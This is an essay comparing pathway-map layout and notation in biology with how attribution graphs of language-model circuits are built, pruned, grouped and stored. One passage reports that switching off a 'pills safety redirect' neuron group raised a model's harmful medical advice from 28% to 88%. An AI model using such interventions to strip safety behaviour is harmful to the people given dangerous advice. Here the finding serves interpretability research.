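On a hand-drawn map, the position of a process can show where in the cell it happens, when it happens, and what function it serves, according to *Signalling maps in cancer research* (Kondratova, Sompairac and colleagues, 2018). The paper's map of DNA repair uses position in all three ways. The cell cycle is at the top, the repair mechanisms are at the bottom, and the checkpoints that coordinate them are in between. If an overlay turns the middle layer red, a reader can tell which kind of process has changed before reading any labels.

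Enjalbert, Jourdan and Portais (2011), in *Intuitive Visualization and Analysis of Multi-Omics Data and Application to Escherichia coli*, wanted a map of bacterial metabolism that followed textbook conventions, with glycolysis running down the page to a circular citric acid cycle. The automatic tools they tried could not produce this layout, so they arranged the network's 774 components and 1,232 interactions by hand. They put metabolism in the centre and surrounded it with a layer for enzyme control, then one for genes and proteins, then one for gene regulation. In 2018, Mazein and colleagues still considered automatic layouts unable to compete with human-made maps.

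Familiar positions also make comparison easier. Kachnov and colleagues object that computed layouts may put the same reaction in different places for different models, so a biologist who compares two models must first find the reaction in each. Their software reuses KEGG's coordinates and removes the parts that are not in the model.

### The case for automatic layout

The most obvious argument against hand-drawn layouts is labour. *ReactionFlow* (Dang, Murray and colleagues, 2015) points out that hand-drawn figures take a lot of work to create or change, and that new data can't be added to them automatically. The *MicroMap* project (2025), which mapped the metabolism of gut microbes, had 8,635 reactions to draw and a team of students working part-time for 14 weeks. It gave priority to reactions that transform one compound into another and included only a small subset of those that move compounds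 in and out of cells, so a biologist whose experiment mainly affected transport would find few relevant reactions to colour with their measurements.

Software can also lay out any part of a network. Enjalbert and colleagues wrote a Cytoscape plugin that extracts the changed components and their immediate neighbours. The changed components might be far apart on the original map, with hundreds of unchanged ones between them. Kondratova and colleagues had this problem within a single map, because a molecule with several functions can be close to the other members of only one group. They solved it by making a separate layout for each group, and suggest automatic layouts for maps of everything that happens to one molecule.

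A computed layout can also make room for detail. Pathview's Graphviz view shows the same nodes and edges as the KEGG map but can split a node into individual genes, so the genes measured at +2 and −2 each get their own box. A finished KEGG drawing has no space to replace one box with 30. However, the Graphviz view loses KEGG's notes about tissues, locations and timing.

Generic layout algorithms have weaknesses that hand-drawn layouts avoid. Jia, Choi and colleagues (2010), in *MetNetGE*, complain that these algorithms turn large networks into hairballs. They are also poorly suited to chemical reactions. *ReactomeFIViz* (2014) explains that each edge in a Cytoscape network can join only two nodes, while a reaction can have several inputs, several outputs and an enzyme. Its developers therefore put Reactome's hand-drawn diagrams in a window inside Cytoscape.

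### Layout methods from 2025 and 2026

The two sides often treat "drawn by hand" and "always in the same place" as the same thing, but software can also assign fixed positions. Li's circular layout computes each compound's position from its chemical formula. The angle depends on the ratio of hydrogen to carbon atoms. The distance from the centre depends on the weight of nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur relative to carbon. For C₂₆H₄₃NO₅, the two numbers are

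43/26 = 1.65 and (14 + 5 × 16)/(26 × 12) = 0.30

Li could add a newly discovered product of caffeine to a map at once, because its formula determined its position. But compounds with the same formula get the same position. Glucose-6-phosphate and fructose-6-phosphate share a formula, so the second reaction of glycolysis, which converts one to the other, would start and end at the same point. Li's software can move overlapping nodes apart, though this departs somewhat from the principle of fixed positions.

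Other recent software combines manual and automatic layout. *PathwayDesigner* (Sauro, 2026) describes an editor that uses a force-directed layout but lets the user lock chosen molecules in place, so a biologist can arrange the citric acid cycle in a circle and leave the rest to the program. The editor also gives each reaction its own point, attached by springs to all its participants, which suits reactions with several inputs.

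*A standardized workflow for kinetic metabolic model curation and dissemination* (2026) recommends automatic layout for new or small models and the standard KEGG or Escher arrangement for well-known pathways. This is sensible because a familiar arrangement helps only readers who already know the map.

### How little testing there has been

Nobody seems to have shown biologists the same data on both kinds of layout and measured what they noticed. Dang and colleagues evaluated their program by interviewing two experts. Kachnov and colleagues compared their software with six other tools, using a model with 95 reactions for which a hand-drawn Escher map already existed. They scored the tools on nine features, including whether they run in a web browser and whether they can save maps in Escher's format, which their own software was designed to do. They also applied their software to four pathways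 in 90 models, which tests whether the method works on many organisms but not whether people read the results correctly.

Sauro reports that PathwayDesigner read 1,062 published models and wrote them back without change. This is good evidence that the software won't damage a file, but it doesn't show whether the diagrams are clear. The arguments about familiarity and flexibility are plausible, but for now biologists have to choose between layouts without evidence about which leads to fewer mistakes.

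### Common misreadings

Readers can misunderstand an overlay on either kind of layout. The most common data are RNA levels, and readers may mistake a red box for an active enzyme. Enjalbert and colleagues gave RNA, proteins, enzyme activities and reactions separate symbols, then coloured the map with another team's measurements of *E. coli* at different growth rates. RNA and protein levels had a correlation of 0.68 for glycolysis but only 0.04 for the pentose phosphate pathway, another route for breaking down sugar. In fast-growing cells, most of the pentose phosphate pathway's genes made more RNA and a larger share of the carbon went through the pathway, but its protein levels did not increase. Somebody who saw only the RNA would have correctly guessed that the pathway's share of carbon rose, but would probably have been wrong about the cause.

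Even directly measured reaction rates can be misread. On the same map, glycolysis was colored yellow, meaning unchanged, because the rates were shown relative to how fast the cells took up glucose. In absolute terms, glycolysis was faster in the fast-growing cells.

Readers can also mistake a missing measurement for a lack of change. According to its release notes, Pathview had a bug that gave a value of 0 to nodes whose genes all lacked data, so the nodes looked unchanged. The developers fixed it, but colours still have no agreed meanings. Grey means "unchanged" in Pathview, "no data" on Enjalbert and colleagues' map, and "not significantly enriched" in Reactome's overview. Green means "lower" in Pathview and "unchanged" in KEGGViewer.

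Duplicated nodes can make one result look like several. Jia and colleagues describe users who found two regions with similar colours and thought they had discovered two groups of genes that behave alike, but the program had drawn the same group twice. A map that repeats ATP in 20 places would likewise show one ATP measurement as 20 red dots.

Finally, a fixed map draws attention to what biologists already know. Reactome covers only a little over half of human proteins, so even a huge change in one of the others can't appear on its diagrams. The arrangement also affects what readers notice. Enjalbert and colleagues put metabolism in the middle of their map, and note that somebody interested in overall regulation could build the same network around its regulators. Automatic layout makes that rearrangement easier, but it can't place a protein usefully if nobody has recorded any of its interactions.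 To avoid overlooking missing proteins, a biologist can list, next to the map, the largest changes that have no node on it.

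## How circuits in neural networks are drawn today

Researchers who draw neural network circuits have to construct the parts of the map first, whereas biologists can colour a map of known molecules. Many of these researchers now use attribution graphs, following the method Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025.

### Building the graph

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention layers copy information between tokens, and layers called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each token. The MLPs contain the neurons that respond to many unrelated things.

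Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' output with as few active units as possible. These units are called features. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on a given token.

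The model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model. It predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a "local" version. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves to each token from the others. These changes guarantee that the local version gives exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach it in the same way.

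The attribution graph of this local model has four types of node:

- A token node stands for a token in the prompt.
- A feature node stands for one feature that is active on one token, so a feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes.
- An error node stands for one of the corrections. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot trace where the error came from.
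- An output node stands for a token that the model might produce next.

The weight of an edge from one feature to another is

edge weight = a × w

where a is the source's activation and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The connection includes routes through attention but not routes through other features. With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions simply add up, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

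Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2.5 and three incoming edges. A Texas feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 1 contributes 3, and an error node contributes −1. The total is 4, so the feature is active. Without the Texas feature, the total would be 2, and the graph predicts that "say Austin" would switch off.

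### Pruning

To cut down a graph's millions of edges, software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output. It ignores plus and minus signs and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a route is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its routes to the output. If the matrix A contains the rescaled edges and I is the identity matrix, the influences are

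B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers routes of one edge, A² routes of two, and so on. For example, suppose an output gets 75% of its input from feature Y and 25% from token X, and Y gets 75% of its own input from X. X's influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.81. That is more than Y's 0.75, although X's direct edge is much smaller.

By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, as described earlier, and keeps one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. The table shows how different node thresholds change the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness is roughly the share of the nodes' inputs that the remaining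 graph accounts for, weighted toward influential nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are much larger than this one. Some of their edges may matter less than their rank suggests, because the software ignores the edges' signs and so counts two large edges as influential even when they cancel each other out.

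### Supernodes and the acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues explain their diagrams with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, and all three features promote the same later nodes, so the researchers draw them as one supernode.

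Researchers group features by hand because the right grouping depends on the prompt. For example, in a graph about Michael Jordan, the group of features (or "supernode") for his name includes one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The researchers tried several automatic clustering methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. Transcoders also split one idea across many features. When the team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature that was active on all twelve.

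The acronym diagram has the prompt at the bottom and the answer at the top. A path runs from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for that word, then to features for saying its initial in the right place, and then to "say DAG" and the output. Features for being inside an acronym also promote the answer. The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph.

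To test the diagram, they choose a supernode and reverse the activation of every feature in it, since switching the features off often has too little effect. They then draw the results over the same diagram, showing each other supernode's activity as a fraction of its original level and which outputs are now likely. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features.

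Each box's value is a total over its features, so opposite changes can cancel out, as they can on a KEGG node. The researchers reduce this risk by preferring groups whose members promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. The number of features in a box also affects the test. The "say _A" box contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six. Reversing "say _A" had little effect on the output until the researchers set it to −5 times its original activation.

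Some of the agreement between the diagram and the tests is automatic, because while attention stays fixed, suppressing a feature changes its immediate neighbours through the same connections the researchers used to calculate the edges. Effects two or more steps away and changes in the model's answer are more informative. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first. In a separate test, disturbances had similar effects on the local replacement model and the original model after one layer, but the effects diverged over further layers, so short routes on these diagrams are more trustworthy than long ones.

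### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues drew and tested their Dallas diagram in the same way. They also found that suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly changed the Texas features. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model output the capitals of other states.

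The researchers took the California features for the "Sacramento" test from a second graph, made from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Some other swaps, all involving places that are not US states, needed stronger activations. The researchers suggest that the features for these places may fit the circuit less naturally.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the long and short routes from Dallas to "Austin" form a coherent feedforward loop in Alon's classification, the pattern that can delay a gene's response in bacteria. They often saw such pairs of routes on other prompts. They compare only the pattern of arrows and don't suggest that the loop delays anything in a language model.

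The researchers report that when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. They did not find the raw graphs particularly useful without an interactive viewer, and they consider the viewer one of their most important contributions.

### Explaining attention

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can leave out the most interesting step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show why the model drew information from that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues say that on many prompts this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

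Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. An attention layer contains many "heads", each with its own attention pattern. A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying numbers from the token that receives information by numbers from the token that supplies it. If features make up both sets of numbers, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features:

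score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is a feature's activation on the receiving token, bⱼ is a feature's activation on the supplying token, and wᵢⱼ depends on the head. With a hundred features on each token, there are 10,000 terms, so the software lists them in order of size. It also calculates how much of each edge passes through each head.

For the "Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from those heads' input at the first "Sally", the model gave generic names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when one stops working.

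They also studied a multiple-choice question. The earlier graph had shown only that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the prompt. The new lists showed that the relevant heads draw information from options with an active "correct answer" feature. Weakening that feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice.

The new graphs have drawbacks. To keep the number of routes through attention manageable, Kamath and colleagues used features that describe the activations at each layer, and gave up the transcoder that replaces the MLPs. As a result, the effects through MLPs are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The lists also don't automatically show why a head did not attend to the other tokens.

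OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, represents attention with separate nodes in its circuit graphs. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, describes the team's graphs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Triangles stand for attention features and circles for transcoder features. Selecting a triangle brings up a list of the feature pairs that explain where that attention feature gets its information.

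### Connections that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but the transcoder also has "global weights" that are the same for every prompt. The global weight between two features measures how well the first feature's output vector matches the second feature's input vector. Multiplying this weight by the first feature's activation gives the part of the edge between them that does not pass through attention.

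Global weights are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features write to and read from the same lists of numbers, so they are all connected to some extent. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text, in which case the weight has no effect. Similarly, a pooled pathway map can show a route that no cell contains. When Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

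One remedy is to multiply each global weight by the source's average activation when the target is active. Two features with a weight of 10 that are never active together then score 0, while a pair with a weight of 0.5 scores 2 if the source's average activation is 4 when the target is active. This correction made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. But it also removes the strongest inhibition, because a feature that always prevents another from becoming active is never active with it.

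Another remedy is to study a narrow task. For the problem 36 + 59, the attribution graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed only the last digit of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, from 95 to 98. Ameisen and colleagues then calculated global weights among features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and could interpret most of the edges. Features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the "6 + 9" feature seen in the 36 + 59 graph and also from a "7 + 8" feature, which that graph could not show.

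### Automatic grouping and labelling

One or two hours per graph is too slow for examining thousands of prompts, so three groups have tried to create supernodes automatically.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by testing them on four or five variations of the original prompt, written by a language model. A program records where each feature is most active. In the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature peaks on "is". In the variations it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before the word "capital". Fixed rules therefore label it "Say (capital)" and merge it with other features that have the same role and name. A researcher can check which rule produced each label.

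The program put 458 of the 1,182 features in a Dallas graph into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83. A human annotator had put 21 features into five, with a completeness of 0.70. Including more features tends to raise completeness, so the higher score does not show that the automatic groups are better. Swap tests are more informative. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and activated those for Texas, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. The human labels supplied only the Texas side of each swap, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

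Over all 2,450 pairs of states, the swaps worked 72.8% of the time, against 0.7% for random features. These are best-case figures, since the researchers tried several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, but they did the same for the random features. The success rate was 77.8% for a task about book authors and only 18.9% for one about painters.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups a model's own neurons by how similar they are in two respects, how much each word in the prompt contributes to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. It avoids grouping neurons that push the answer in opposite directions. Completely opposed neurons made up at most 0.1% of the pairs within its groups, compared with 10% to 23% for simpler clustering methods. A person has to choose the number of groups.

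Language models then write a label for each group, and another model predicts the group's behaviour from the label. Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas circuit. For the group's effect on the answer, the average correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.81 with the automatic labels and 0.65 with an expert's. For the prompt's effect on the group, it was about 0.78 with both. The comparison favours the automatic labels, because the test used the best of 20 for each group.

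They also tried the method on a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice. This was a harder test because nobody had worked out the circuit beforehand. The model gave such advice in 28% of its replies. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, so the label was at least roughly right.

The simplest method gives a language model the features' descriptions and asks it to sort the features into groups, called supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this with GPT-5 mini, which cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. Another language model read a description of each supernode and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it, or which five of ten texts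 activated it.

| Supernodes | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, from all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the automatic groups, because the program sorted features by the same kind of description that the judge saw. On the second test, which is fairer, people and the program scored about the same.

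On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the program found a supernode for the intermediate state or country 97 times. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known circuit. Patel and colleagues explain that the program ignores the edges between features and each feature's layer and position in the text. They also had it annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences. Another model chose ten for people to review, and two were interesting. In one, river features were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt never mentions water.

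All three groups relied partly on questions about capitals, for which researchers already understood the circuit. The groups judged the supernodes with language models or interventions, and did not test whether people could make better predictions from the finished diagrams.

### Tools and drawing conventions

Researchers outside Anthropic can make these graphs with free software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for small open models and a viewer on Neuronpedia, where people can label, share and test graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes another library that trains transcoders and lets users draw their own groups, connect them and intervene on a whole group at once. People still do some of the work by hand. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that also take in images, human experts derive the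 final circuit from each graph.

Images make the graphs much larger, because the same feature can be active at hundreds of places in a picture. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces features in an image generator, where a typical graph of an image feature starts with about 10,000 nodes. The software merges all the copies of a feature into one node and adds up their edges, which leaves about 1,000 nodes before any pruning. It records where each feature was active, but Mazur and colleagues warn that merging can hide effects that cancel between different parts of the image.

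Circuit diagrams don't seem to have a shared notation yet. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a node's colour shows its component type, its size shows its importance, and fainter edges are less important. Birardi and Paulo use an edge's thickness to show its influence. The colours for positive and negative also vary. Ameisen and colleagues use green for positive connections and purple for negative ones, but in their plots of how features affect number outputs, red means a feature makes a number more likely and blue means less likely. In Arora and colleagues' diagram of the Dallas circuit, red is negative and blue is positive.

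## Which biological conventions carry over to neural network diagrams

Neural network researchers already use several conventions that biologists argued over, mostly because the researchers ran into the same problems. But nobody seems to have tested a set of biological conventions on circuit diagrams, so any judgement about how well such a set would work is an inference from biologists' experience and from how attribution graphs work.

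### Typed arrows

Every edge in an attribution graph shows roughly how much one node adds to another, but Ameisen and colleagues explain that its weight can combine a direct effect with one that passes through attention.

A diagram could use one arrowhead for the part of an edge that is direct and another for the part that goes through attention. Software could separate them fairly easily, because the direct part is the first feature's activation times the global weight. If an edge has a weight of 3, the activation is 4 and the global weight is 0.5, then 2 of the 3 came directly and 1 came through attention. When the features are on different tokens, the whole weight must have come through attention, since nothing else moves information between tokens.

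The full graph gives each node's token, so a careful reader can sometimes work out an arrow's type. Supernode diagrams usually leave the tokens out. In the acronym diagram, the arrow from "Digital" to the features for saying "D" goes through attention, but it looks the same as an arrow between two groups on the final token.

A special arrow for attention would still hide a lot of detail. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) points out that dozens of attention components can affect a single edge. The OpenMOSS team draws attention features as separate nodes, so its graphs distinguish feature types by node shape and use the same arrow throughout.

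Some features change how much information attention carries between two tokens, much as an enzyme changes the speed of a reaction without supplying the material. An SBGN process description draws the enzyme's effect as an arrow pointing at the process, and a circuit diagram could draw these features' effect the same way. Each term in the attention score is zero unless both of its features are active, so SBGN's AND symbol could join them. This is an inference from the formula, not a published proposal. OpenMOSS's graphs instead list the feature pairs beside the drawing.

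Arrows could also show the evidence for an effect, with a solid line if researchers have confirmed it by intervention and a dashed line if they have only computed it. Ameisen and colleagues do something similar with boxes. After suppressing one supernode, they outline in orange the other supernodes they expected to be affected.

Marking individual arrows is harder. If A affects C both directly and through B, suppressing A tests both routes at once. To test only the direct arrow, a researcher has to hold B at its original value. Researchers can do this in a neural network, but even a pruned graph may have too many edges to test one by one. Ameisen and colleagues usually alter a whole supernode, choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and check whether other supernodes change in the expected direction.

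Some results are also hard to classify as confirmed or unconfirmed. In the 36 + 59 example, suppressing the 6 gave 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

### A declared level of abstraction

Each SBGN map uses one of three languages, and readers can tell from the language what the map's boxes mean. Researchers could similarly state in a circuit diagram's caption whether its nodes are attention heads, neurons, features or groups of features. They usually explain this somewhere in the text.

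The level at which circuits are compared can determine whether two models seem to share one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections, but much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, some heads had tied scores, and the overlap between heads fell sharply when they broke the ties at random.

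A caption should also state whether a diagram shows one computation or a general method. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, calls attribution graphs "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

The general method may look quite different. The review mentions evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show features that look up particular combinations of digits, perhaps because transcoders can "shatter" a geometric shape into separate features. Software can derive most of an activity flow map from a process description, but it probably couldn't derive the helix from one graph of lookup features.

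### One node per feature or one per token

An attribution graph repeats a feature for every token on which it is active, much as Kitano's diagrams repeat a protein for each of its states. Drawing each feature once would be closer to Kohn's maps, where each protein appears once. Researchers already draw features this way when they study global weights, and Mazur and colleagues merged the repeated features in their graphs of an image generator.

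Merging can't create a loop, because each feature belongs to one layer and its edges lead only to later layers. But it can create a false route. Suppose feature A activates feature B on the first token. On the fifth token, something else activates B, and B then promotes C. The merged drawing shows a route from A through B to C, although A had no effect on C. A map that pools liver cells and neurons can mislead readers in the same way.

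Biologists' experience with stored models suggests keeping the full graph in a file and merging the copies only in a drawing. A reader who doubted a route in the drawing could then check the file to see whether it exists on any token.

### One stored graph, many drawings

Of the biological conventions, storing a graph separately from its drawings has carried over most fully. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), by Neuronpedia's founder, describes a file format for attribution graphs based on Anthropic's data files. Users can save and share different partial drawings of one graph. They can also upload graphs made with other methods or models, as researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI have done. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, according to the review by Lindsey and colleagues.

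The table shows what a file has to contain, according to Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*.

| Information | Status in the format |
|---|---|
| Model and prompt | Required |
| Type, layer and token position of each node | Required |
| Weight of each edge | Required |
| Dictionary that the features came from | Optional |
| Pruning thresholds | Optional |
| Program that made the graph, and its version | Optional |
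| Whether an edge passes through attention | No field |
| Results of interventions on an edge | No field |
| Rule used to group features | No field |

The most serious gap is probably that the format makes the dictionary optional. A dictionary is the set of features that one training run produced, and a feature's number is meaningless without it. A file can therefore pass the format's checks even if readers can't look up its features.

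The format also has no natural place for a merged feature, because every node must have a token position. It stores saved supernodes in the same file as the graph without defining how to record them, whereas SBML has a separate package for layout. These faults would be easy to fix. Getting other groups to adopt the format may be harder, since the operators of one website maintain it, and biologists needed years of meetings to agree on SBML and SBGN.

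### Stable identifiers and evidence

Neuronpedia gives each feature an address made up of a model, a dictionary and a number, such as feature 5522 in a layer-22 dictionary for Gemma 3 4B. Within that dictionary, the address identifies a feature as well as a UniProt identifier identifies a protein. But if researchers train a new dictionary on the same model, feature 5522 in the new dictionary will probably be unrelated to feature 5522 in the old one.

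Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how many features reappear after retraining. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reproduce a layer's activity instead of an MLP's output. All of them used the same data and the same layer of GPT-2, and differed only in their random starting values. Each produced 16,384 features. The researchers counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

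On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

At that average, ten features chosen at random would all have matches in another run only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Ten features from a circuit diagram should all have matches more often, because researchers draw the most influential features, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions. This prediction about diagrams is an inference, since they studied single features and did not compare whole circuits.

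Stability also depends on the choice of method. The simplest type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reproduced the layer's activity less accurately. *Aligned Training* (2026) presents another way to train more consistent dictionaries. It also disputes an earlier remedy, arguing that it appeared stable because the runs shared their starting values.

The unstable features from one run together covered nearly the same region of the model's activity as those from another, so they are not just noise. Similarly, two maps can describe the same field with different axes, such as north and east or north-east and north-west. An identifier could therefore refer to a region instead of a single feature, much as a Reactome node can stand for several interchangeable proteins. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs,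 which is perhaps the closest thing so far to a reference list.

A feature's label can't serve as its identifier. Autoencoders trained on a version of GPT-2 with random, untrained weights still had features with convincing automatic labels. Careful people also mislabel features, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

BioPAX lets curators link an interaction to the articles and experiments that support it, and this convention is easier to carry over to circuit diagrams. A similar record for a circuit edge could list who altered which features, by how much, on which prompts and with what result. Neuronpedia's graph viewer has let users make such changes since August 2025 (Lin 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*), so it could presumably save the results too.

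Existing proposals mostly concern the evidence for a whole circuit or paper. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes interventions, tests on new data, comparison with a random baseline, and stability across random starts. When tried on a toy circuit explanation, its auditing tool found good causal evidence but no check of whether another random start would give the same circuit.

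### A stated context

Neuronpedia's format requires the model and prompt, which already gives a reader more context than many pathway maps do. The strongest case for stating more comes from *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 paper about borrowing methods from network neuroscience, which studies the brain as a graph. It argues that researchers who make a claim about a graph of a neural network should declare:

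- which components are the nodes;
- how they turned signed or directed effects into edges;
- which prompts the graph covers;
- which null model they used, meaning the random graphs that they compared it with;
- what behaviour the graph should predict.

Without such a "graph contract", according to the paper, claims about a network's structure mainly reflect how the data was prepared. The paper reports no experiments, but it lists eight possible tests and the result that would count as failing each one. One test is whether highly connected features connect to one another more than they would in random graphs with the same number of edges per node.

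*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Mahale searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose which of two people's names completes a sentence. He tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published software, and 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that mattered most.

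Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, credited the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, credited the late layers.

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, but even a 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 200-edge one would share only 5% by the same measure. The fairest comparison is between circuits of equal size, which disagreed about whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The study covers one small model and one task, and the nodes in its circuits are attention heads and MLPs, so attribution graphs may be more or less consistent.

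Stating the settings would help readers understand why two diagrams disagree, but it wouldn't show which one is right. Standardising the most influential setting wouldn't be enough either, because when Mahale did that, the statements still differed 59% of the time.

The null model matters just as much when researchers count patterns. Michael Kenney wrote a program that searches Neuronpedia's files for network motifs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) recommends it as an example of borrowing from another field. Kenney's post, *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, reports that feedforward loops were unusually common in all 99 graphs examined and that none had a three-node cycle. LessWrong automatically rejected the post for relying on AI-generated text, which is a reason for caution but doesn't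 make the analysis wrong.

A more specific problem with the analysis is that some of its random graphs must have contained cycles, which attribution graphs cannot contain. Edges in an attribution graph always lead to later layers, so any three nodes that are all joined to one another must form a feedforward loop. The post says that its random graphs followed the same rule, but it also reports that cycles were rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones, which would be impossible if neither kind could have any. Cycles in the random graphs would by themselves make feedforward loops look unusually common in the real ones. If the three arrows pointed in random directions, two of the eight possible arrangements would be cycles. *A Path Already Walked* recommends random graphs that preserve the order of the layers for this sort of reason.

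### Declared rules for grouping

Biologists have never agreed on where one pathway ends and another begins, but MetaCyc's curators publish their criteria for setting the boundaries. Researchers who group features into supernodes could do the same. Birardi and Paulo already publish fixed rules, while Ameisen and colleagues give general preferences and then group features by hand.

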